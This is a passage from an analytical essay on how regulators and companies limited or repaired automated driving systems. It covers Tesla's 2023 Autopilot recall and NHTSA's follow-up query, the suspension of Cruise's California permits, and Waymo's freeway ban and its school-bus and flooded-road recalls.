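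These findings are evidence of how people crashed while using Autopilot, but they don't establish how often people crashed or whether they would have crashed less without it. Tesla learns automatically of a crash mainly when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the report. The 467 crashes are therefore an unknown share of all crashes involving Autopilot, and they exclude any collisions that Autopilot may have prevented.

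### The five parts of the remedy

NHTSA presented its conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings starting in October 2023. Tesla agreed to a recall on 5 December and filed it a week later as recall 23V-838. The company wrote that it was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, going back to Model S cars built in October 2012.

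The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA later listed in a letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Change | Hard limit or supervision requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that the steering has switched off | An optional setting that makes an accidental override switch off the cruise control as well | Hard limit, but only for drivers who choose it |
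| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic lights and other traffic controls | Supervision requirement |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the moments after activation | Supervision requirement |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after repeated forced switch-offs | Hard limit once it begins, but only monitoring can trigger it |
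| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only | Supervision requirement |

The setting in the first row reduces Autopilot's authority the most. Previously, drivers turned on cruise control with one pull of a stalk and added steering with another, so one could stop while the other stayed on. With the new setting, a single pull starts both, and an accidental override stops both. The car then slows noticeably, which alerts the driver to the change. The driver still has to start steering, but the car no longer holds its speed in the meantime.

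The suspension also takes authority away from Autopilot, which stays off for a week however attentive the driver has become. But a suspension takes a lot to trigger. A driver gets a "strike" by ignoring an alert until it escalates or by needing frequent warnings, and Autopilot shuts off after three strikes. The suspension follows three or five of these shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera. On that description, a driver could get nine or fifteen strikes before losing Autopilot for a week. The penalty may deter people who habitually ignore warnings, but it can't prevent a driver's first long glance at a phone, which is enough to cause a crash.

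None of the five parts directly addressed loss of grip, although such crashes made up almost a third of the 467. Tesla separately released one update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres ride up on a film of water, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised both kinds of crash with Tesla before the recall, and it asked the company why the recall included neither update.

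### The limit that Tesla left out

Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer "is designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", unless the car is using the version made for city streets. A controlled-access highway has ramps instead of junctions, so nobody turns across the traffic and there are few pedestrians or cyclists. But drivers could turn on Autopilot on other roads both before and after the recall. Tesla stressed in its advice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, that the recall did not disable Autosteer or any feature that relied on it.

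The obvious alternative to more driver monitoring was to prevent Autopilot from starting outside the conditions Tesla had described for its use (its operational design domain). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control supports this kind of hard limit.

Limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would almost certainly have kept it off in the two crashes that NHTSA described in detail. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and someone died. That rural highway had cross traffic, so the limit would have applied there. In March 2023, another Model Y seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. School buses don't normally let children off on controlled-access highways.

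The update weakens any argument that Tesla lacked the technology to restrict Autosteer by road type. The new software applied additional checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, so the car must have had some means of telling the roads apart. But refusing to operate requires more accuracy than issuing a warning. If the car misread its location on a controlled-access highway and stopped steering at speed, it could cause the sort of crash that the recall was meant to prevent. Tesla could have avoided most of that danger by blocking only new activations and warning the driver well before the highway ended.

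A road limit would also have had drawbacks. A careful driver who finds Autopilot helpful on a long rural road would lose it, along with any safety benefit it brings there. Many crashes would still have happened, because cars also lose traction on motorways, and emergency vehicles stop there. NHTSA's published tables sort the crashes by type, not by road, so they do not show how many of the 467 happened on roads for which Autosteer was not intended. If a large share did, Tesla passed over the most reliable protection available.

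Tesla justifies its preference for warnings by saying that the driver operates the car at all times. If so, a crash that an attentive driver could have avoided is misuse of the product, and the remedy is to encourage proper use. Some cases fit that view. In one fatal crash, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's house in Texas. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. But NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which weakens Tesla's position. A manufacturer that can predict misuse is better placed to prevent it than two million drivers acting separately.

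### Whether the update worked

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. CBT News reports that the agency used the same procedure for Waymo's school-bus software in November 2026. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened the Tesla query, lists 20 crashes, none with a reported injury, in cars that already had the update. All 20 belonged to the three types from the earlier investigation. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override.

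NHTSA's test centre had also tried the new software. With the cabin camera covered, its staff could not identify any difference between the old and new versions in when the sequence of warnings began. Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, at first reported this as a finding about the warnings in general, but the preliminary test did not show whether the update made a difference when the camera had a clear view. It does suggest that a driver could escape at least some of the stricter monitoring by taping over the camera. It also raises a doubt about the update's effect in older cars, which have no cabin camera.

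The setting that switched off steering and cruise control together was not the default on cars that received the update, so owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on. NHTSA's testers found that they could easily turn it off again, even while driving. Drivers who don't know that they sometimes cancel the steering by accident have little reason to look for the setting. Tesla could also alter the remedy after installation, and it had already changed the sensitivity and timing of the extra checks that follow activation.

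The recall has gone extremely well by one measure, the share of cars fixed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by January 2026. The first quarterly report, in May 2024, had already shown about 90%. Recalls that require a visit to a garage seldom do as well.

But the 98.8% completion figure counts the cars that received the update, and doesn't measure whether it prevented crashes. Counting repairs is a fair way to measure progress when garages replace faulty airbag inflators, because replacing the part removes the hazard. Tesla's update was meant to change what drivers do, yet a car counts as remedied once the software is installed, even if the owner covers the camera and never turns on the optional setting.

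The 20 crashes cannot settle the matter either, because we can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove. If the updated cars had driven 200 million miles on Autopilot by then, 20 crashes would mean one for every 10 million miles, but if they had driven a billion, it would be one for every 50 million. Even with the right mileage, the rate would be uncertain, because a count of 20 is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 12 to 31.

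Raw counts can also mislead in Tesla's favour. In the last year of the investigation's data, NHTSA attributed about 17 crashes a month to the three types. The 20 crashes in updated cars happened over roughly four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. The drop is hard to interpret because the cars received the update in stages, NHTSA's tally was preliminary, and nobody outside the company and the agency knows how much people used Autopilot in either period.

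Without mileage data, the mix of crash types can still give a rough indication of whether the update worked. The recall did not address loss of grip, so those crashes can serve as a comparison group. If the update had sharply reduced frontal and override crashes, loss-of-grip crashes should have made up a larger share of the total.

| Crash type | Whole investigation, 2018 to August 2023 | Its last year only | Updated cars, to April 2024 |
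|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 (45%) | 68 (31%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of grip | 145 (31%) | 92 (43%) | 6 (30%) |
| Accidental override | 111 (24%) | 56 (26%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 216 | 20 |

The share of loss-of-grip crashes did not rise after the update. It was almost the same as in the whole investigation and lower than in the investigation's last year. This is slight evidence against the remedy, though 20 crashes are too few to support a strong conclusion. Tesla's separate hydroplaning update could also have reduced loss-of-grip crashes at about the same time, which would hide an improvement in the other two types.

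Much better evidence should exist. In a letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot in use, separated by whether the car had the update. It also asked how many warnings, strikes and suspensions the cars had issued, how many owners had turned on the optional setting, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. Cars with a camera and recent hardware received the update first, so for a time updated and older software were on the road together. Those two groups of cars differed in equipment and probably in their owners, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the update, but it would be far more informative than a list of 20 crashes.

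Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the recall before the data came in. He told Krisher that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with, and he doubted that much analysis lay behind the changes. On this view, the recall was a way to pacify the regulator. The optional setting best supports his criticism, since it is hard to think of a safety reason for leaving it off by default. His account of Tesla's motives is less convincing, because the public documents contain little about them beyond the company's statement that it disagreed with NHTSA and wanted to resolve the case.

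### Whether monitoring makes drivers attentive

The recall rests on the assumption that drivers who receive more warnings will pay more attention to the road. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Together they drove roughly 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered nearly 3,900 attention warnings.

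Drivers responded to the warnings, usually within a few seconds and by nudging the wheel. After the first week, warnings escalated beyond the initial reminder about two-thirds less often. But as the weeks went by, drivers spent more of the time around each warning looking away from the road or with their hands off the wheel, and they let go of the wheel sooner after a warning ended. They had learned that the car required an occasional nudge, and they fitted their other activities around it. In a companion study of a Volvo system, the institute found that drivers were more likely to do other things with the assistance on than when driving unaided.

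Such a nudge is as poor a sign of attention as the operators' written logs that Bainbridge described. The Tesla study is small, though, and its warnings depended on force applied to the steering wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to satisfy with a habitual hand movement, so the results do not show that all monitoring fails. But they are reason not to treat a fall in escalated warnings as good evidence of better supervision. If Tesla reported such a fall after the recall, drivers could be watching the road more or just silencing the warnings faster.

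Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, doubts that better sensors can close the gap. Cummings told Krisher that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, and many people come to rely on the system too much. Current cameras would not detect that a driver who is facing forward with open eyes is, in Cummings's words, "a million miles away".

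Monitoring may not prove that a driver is supervising the car, but it can still help. A camera can catch a driver who is looking at a phone, though it may miss one who is daydreaming. How much this helps depends heavily on how soon the warning comes. In 90 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds, so a driver whom the car allowed to look away for ten seconds could have missed it entirely. A warning after three or four seconds would have given many of those drivers a chance to look up, brake and hit the obstacle more slowly or not at all. The manufacturer controls the timing of the warning and can change it with another update.

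### Full Self-Driving, and the end of the name "Autopilot"

During 2025 Tesla used that control to relax the monitoring in Full Self-Driving, letting drivers look away for longer before receiving a warning. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the latest version would allow texting at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and a software update does not change those laws or who is responsible for a crash.

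One argument for flexible monitoring is that constant warnings on an empty road annoy drivers, who then look for ways to defeat the system. Another is that a driver's occasional glance away would matter less if Full Self-Driving became good enough. But drivers would probably become more complacent as the system improved, and they would be unprepared for the failures that remained. Musk's statement concerned Full Self-Driving and did not change the Autopilot recall, but it does show how easily a company can relax a supervision requirement that exists only in its own software, even while the product still legally depends on supervision.

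In 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, and Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited the ruling in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The judge recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV first gave the company time to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences.

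In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. New cars now come with cruise control as standard, and buyers who want the car to steer must pay for Full Self-Driving, a system with more authority than Autopilot. The recall had not ended Autopilot for new buyers, but this change did. The recalled cars kept it.

Changing a system's name is a modest remedy. It may stop some people from expecting too much of the car, a concern NHTSA raised in 2024, but it doesn't change what the software does. Owners who have used a system for years probably base their expectations more on experience than on Tesla's name for it.

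Most federal attention has likewise moved to Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation into crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis. The agency is examining how well the software detects that its cameras' visibility is impaired, and how it then alerts the driver. Electrek counted nine incidents in that investigation, one of them fatal, with six more under review. A separate investigation covered 58 incidents in which cars ran red lights, crossed into oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws. A third concerned Tesla's delays in reporting crashes.

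All three were still on the list of federal investigations in September 2026, according to *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026). NHTSA had just added an audit of the Cybercab, a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel or brake pedal. Requiring the passenger to supervise such a car would be meaningless. However, in July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports.

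Outsiders still can't calculate a crash rate for either product from the federal reports. Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained in June 2026 that NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many vehicles with these systems they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla publishes its own comparisons for Full Self-Driving, but the senators objected to its methods. For example, Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figures therefore leave out a crash if the driver took control six seconds before impact to try to avoid it. NHTSA answers that it designed the reports to give early warning of defects, not to rate safety performance.

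The reports can be hard to use even for a single crash. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and struck an oncoming car, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". This does not show that the system caused the crash. But Tesla had redacted details of the report, and the news coverage had not mentioned driver assistance. When the public may never learn that such a system was engaged, the driver can easily become a moral crumple zone, taking blame that may belong partly to the system.

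The recall query into Autopilot, RQ24009, still appears to be open. NHTSA had announced no conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the query began. The agency could still take any of the steps that safety experts described to Krisher in 2024: ask for a further remedy, require Tesla to restrict where Autopilot works, or have the system disabled until Tesla fixes it. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions were due by 1 July 2024. If they included the weekly mileage, NHTSA has been able to compare crash rates with and without the update for most of the time the query has been open, but it has not published the comparison.

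## Cruise and Waymo in California: suspending a permit or closing the freeways

A robotaxi has no driver to warn or monitor, so after a failure the company and the regulator must repair the software, restrict what the cars may do, or take them off the road. In October 2023 the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Cruise never ran driverless cars in the state again. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from driverless operation on freeways but let it continue everywhere else.

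### Cruise: half the fleet, then none of it

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

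The DMV had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet because it could not yet order a partial restriction. Cruise had good reason to comply, since the DMV could suspend its permits, but the law did not require it to.

Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of accidents and leaves fewer stalled cars in the way of fire engines, but it does not make each remaining car safer. A regulator can impose such a cap before anyone knows what is wrong with the software, which made it a sensible stopgap when the investigation had just begun.

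The cap was still in place on the night of 2 October, when a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

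Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm later reported that staff had meant to play the full video to regulators, but bad internet connections had interrupted it at some meetings and staff had not described the dragging aloud. It did not find that they had intended to deceive anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

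On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Limiting where the cars could run would have been a poor answer to either problem. A car might try to pull over after a collision on any street, so the DMV had no particular type of road to close. Any limit would also have relied largely on Cruise's own account of where its cars were safe, which the DMV had little reason to trust once it believed that Cruise had held back the worst part of a crash. Requiring someone at the wheel was a more plausible restriction, because that person would probably have realised that a woman was under the car. The suspension had much the same effect, since Cruise could then only test with a safety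 driver.

Cruise stopped driverless operation in the rest of the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. A year later the company admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. By then a few of its cars had returned to California roads with safety drivers.

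GM ended Cruise's robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The DMV had only suspended Cruise's permits, so ending the business was GM's decision. The suspension probably contributed, because Cruise lost a year in which Waymo kept expanding, but GM had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and might have ended the business anyway.

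### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA for a June recall, states that on 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

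On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have recognised it but given more weight to avoiding another freeway hazard. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

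The recall covered 3,871 cars. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June. According to the filing, the return to freeways began on 25 June, but MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts it in late July, so the return may have been gradual.

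The remedy did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from a later recall filing, that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly went onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

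On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told reporters that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes him as adding that this happened despite the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incidents.

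The order became public on 17 November. Waymo announced that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, the other two being Miami and Austin. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and no car had hit anything. This is weak evidence that the incursions are harmless, because even after 11 incidents without a collision, the true chance of a collision could still be as high as about one in four per incident.

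Freeway driving was therefore restricted three times in seven months.

| Incidents | Restriction | What had to happen before the cars returned | Who decided on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Limits on freeway driving | Better awareness of closures | Waymo |
| Seven cars in the Bay Area, 18 May | Limits on freeway driving | Waymo finds and addresses the root causes | Waymo |
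| Eleven, 1 October to 9 November | No driverless freeway operation in California; Waymo's own pause elsewhere | Evidence that the corrections work | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere |

The restrictions worked while they lasted, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot drive into a freeway construction zone. The first two times Waymo lifted them, it wanted to resume freeway trips and also judged whether its own repair was good enough, and it was wrong both times. The main change in November was that, in California, Waymo now has to persuade someone else that the repair is good enough.

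### The power to close one type of road

The DMV could issue that order only because of rules it had adopted in April 2026. Under the older rules, it would have had to either suspend Waymo's driverless permits or rely on another voluntary pause. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide on surface streets alone. Suspending all of its Californian service over a fault confined to freeways would have been hard to justify, and the regulator might well have settled for the voluntary pause. The power to restrict only part of a service makes it easier to act early.

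The order applies only to driverless cars. Potter reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. People are therefore supervising the system on the roads where it failed. They may grow complacent, but they are paid to watch the road and can intervene without disrupting a passenger's trip.

Closing the freeways makes trips longer and also adds risk. Freeways are the safest roads per mile for human drivers, partly because they have no junctions, cyclists or pedestrians, and each trip moved to city streets takes a Waymo car past more of all three. If the software is as good on city streets as the company says, the extra risk is small and probably worth accepting to keep the cars away from road crews working a few feet from fast traffic, though nobody has published a calculation.

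The DMV could have imposed a narrower restriction, such as closing freeways to Waymo only at night, when crews do much of their work. That would have kept more of the service running, but it would not have covered a police traffic break in the daytime. It would also have assumed that the fault appears mainly in the conditions seen so far. After two failed repairs, the DMV had reason to want a wider safety margin.

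### What Waymo must show to return

According to MyNewsLA, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review the corrections and keep the restriction in place if it finds that deficiencies remain. There is no timetable, and the public statements contain no numerical standard.

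A standard would be useful, because it takes a lot of driving to show that a rare error has become rarer. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old software entered one closure for every 1,000 it passed. To be 95% confident that new software does better, Waymo would need to drive past about 3,000 closures without entering any. A few weeks of driving without an error could easily fall short of that. Simulations and staged closures on a test track count toward the total only to the extent that they resemble the real closures the cars mishandled, and the failures after June suggest that Waymo's earlier testing missed something important.

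On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, covering 4,488 cars each. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerned police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car following an officer's directions was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November and did not restrict where the cars could drive.

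The recall over hand signals only repairs the software, so the public has to rely on the new version being right. For the problem with closed freeway lanes, Waymo and the DMV have first withdrawn the cars' authority to drive on freeways and left the repair for later, so freeway safety does not yet depend on the repair.

### School buses: a repair without a limit

Waymo had relied on a repair alone once before, with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign from its side to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation that October, describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off,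 and past the extended stop sign.

Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and a car waiting behind or beside a bus would sometimes conclude that it was blocking the bus and move on to clear the way. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, this is a failure of tracking, because the software responded to a real reason, keeping out of the bus's way, but not to the most important one, protecting the children getting off.

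Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that it was dealing with the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school bus pickup and drop-off times. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, an official at NHTSA, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to.

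Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a voluntary recall but refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, and that it considered its recent fixes sufficient. The recall filing, made on 10 December, placed no new limit on the cars. It recorded a repair that Waymo had completed more than three weeks earlier.

The five November violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had counted at least three incidents after 17 November, by which time every affected car had the new software. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining other incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026. The one on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route.

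The district could not enforce its request because Texas law has barred local bodies from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. NHTSA can require a company to remedy a safety defect, but it doesn't license robotaxi services city by city, and in November 2025 it only asked. In California, a request like Austin's could now go to the DMV, whose new rules let it restrict a company's hours.

The halt would have strictly limited when the cars could drive, as the freeway order strictly limits where. School buses run on published schedules, so the dangerous hours are easy to identify. If the district had wanted two hours each morning and two each afternoon on school days, Waymo would have lost 20 of the week's 168 hours, though these include some of the busiest. The children would have been safe from the cars at those times whether or not the company had correctly diagnosed the fault.

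Waymo's best argument against a halt is its safety record. It told Bloomberg that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that holds around schools, and if human drivers replace the robotaxis, a halt could expose children to more danger on balance. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall.

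This argument has force, but an average can't settle a question about a particular situation. A car can be excellent at avoiding pedestrians in general and still have a specific fault near school buses, where children may step out from behind a large vehicle because they expect traffic to have stopped. Waymo stressed that its sensors remained fully able to detect people while a car passed a bus, and that no collisions had occurred. Both points are reassuring, but the law requires drivers to stop instead of trusting them to spot each child in time, and a company whose software has just misjudged the situation has a weak case for an exception.

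### What the later incidents can show

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars, as it had for Tesla's Autopilot recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the repair. The agency is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. According to Bot Mutiny, a blog that quotes the federal file, NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

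The repair may have made incidents less frequent even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year then passed before the query opened, including roughly 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA's incidents cover that whole period and exactly half came after the repair, the weekly number fell by about three quarters. The rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was driving more, as it probably was.

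The same facts can support a much less favourable reading. If the incidents NHTSA counted run only to the end of March, the period after the repair shrinks to about 15 weeks of school. If 70% of the incidents fell within those weeks, the weekly number would have risen by about 40%. Deciding between these readings would require the dates of the incidents and the number of miles driven near school buses. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, but that total includes miles driven at times such as midnight, which are no evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

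Waymo's point about citations has a similar weakness. A citation requires either a bus with a camera or a nearby police officer, and someone to follow up. The months since March also include the summer holiday. Even so, a full autumn term without a citation in Austin, where the district had been quick to issue them, would be real evidence of improvement.

NHTSA can conclude that something is still wrong without knowing the rate, because Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the company corrected the one fault it had described. Either the correction was incomplete or there were other faults, and a halt at school times would have addressed either problem.

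Waymo's broader figures, which account for mileage, show 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes causing injury. If these are anywhere near correct, closing the whole service would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, which is a strong reason to prefer narrow limits to termination. They are much weaker evidence about freeway construction. Waymo has offered freeway trips to the public only since late 2025, with long interruptions, so most of the miles behind the figures probably come from city streets.

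### Flooded roads: the limit first, the repair later

Waymo's handling of flooded roads shows that it can restrict its cars quickly when it chooses to. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted its operations the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The limits applied to all 3,791 cars. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

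In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the limits as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent one. This is a good model for a temporary restriction because the company removes the danger immediately, while the regulator's written demand for a repair stays open.

The limit is less reliable than a freeway closure, however, because a freeway stays in one place, while Waymo has to predict floods from the weather and terrain. A storm worse than forecast could still put a car with the old software in front of deep water. The restriction makes that less likely, and the permanent repair is meant for the cases it misses.

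One empty car in a flood led Waymo to set limits within hours, but 19 violations around school buses in Austin led to none. This is partly because Waymo had no software fix ready for floods, whereas by the time Austin's request became public, it had already installed one for school buses and believed it worked. Limits around the school run would probably also have cost Waymo more. Heavy rain is occasional, so a robotaxi company loses little revenue by avoiding some roads during a storm, but the school run comes twice a day, when many people want a ride. A company left to choose its own limits will tend to accept the cheap ones, and protecting the children in Austin required a fairly expensive one.

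### Control with nobody at the wheel

In most of these incidents, no one was in a position to control the car when it mattered. The exception was on Interstate 280, where a highway patrol officer controlled the car by swerving in front of it. Waymo's remote staff can help when a car is stuck or its software can't determine what to do, but if the software wrongly identifies a road as open, nothing prompts it to request help.

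Humans control a driverless fleet mostly by deciding beforehand where, when and in what weather the cars may run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this, since it doesn't require anyone to steer. The members of Waymo's safety committees plausibly understand the system well enough to answer for it, because they see the incident data and can change the behaviour of every car. Waymo owns the cars, so it can impose a limit on all of them in a day.

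Control of this kind takes days or weeks to work, and somebody has to notice a pattern first. The first car entered a closed freeway in Phoenix on 11 April, but Waymo's committee did not start meeting until 20 April, the day after five more cars had entered closed freeways. The closed-lane incidents that led to the DMV's order began six weeks before it. This kind of control was of no use to the road workers on Route 101 on 5 November.

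Narrowing a company's authority also depends on information that the company holds. Cruise lost its permits partly because the DMV had to learn from another agency what the car had done after its first stop. Waymo's incidents are better documented, partly in its own recall filings, and two of the best known came to light because other people's cameras recorded them. But when the DMV decides whether to reopen the freeways, it will rely largely on Waymo's records of how its cars behave around cones, closed ramps and police vehicles. It can make that decision safer by asking for records of every closure the cars encountered during testing, including those where the specialist at the wheel had to take over.

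## Patriot missile batteries after the 2003 friendly-fire deaths: returning the decision to the crew

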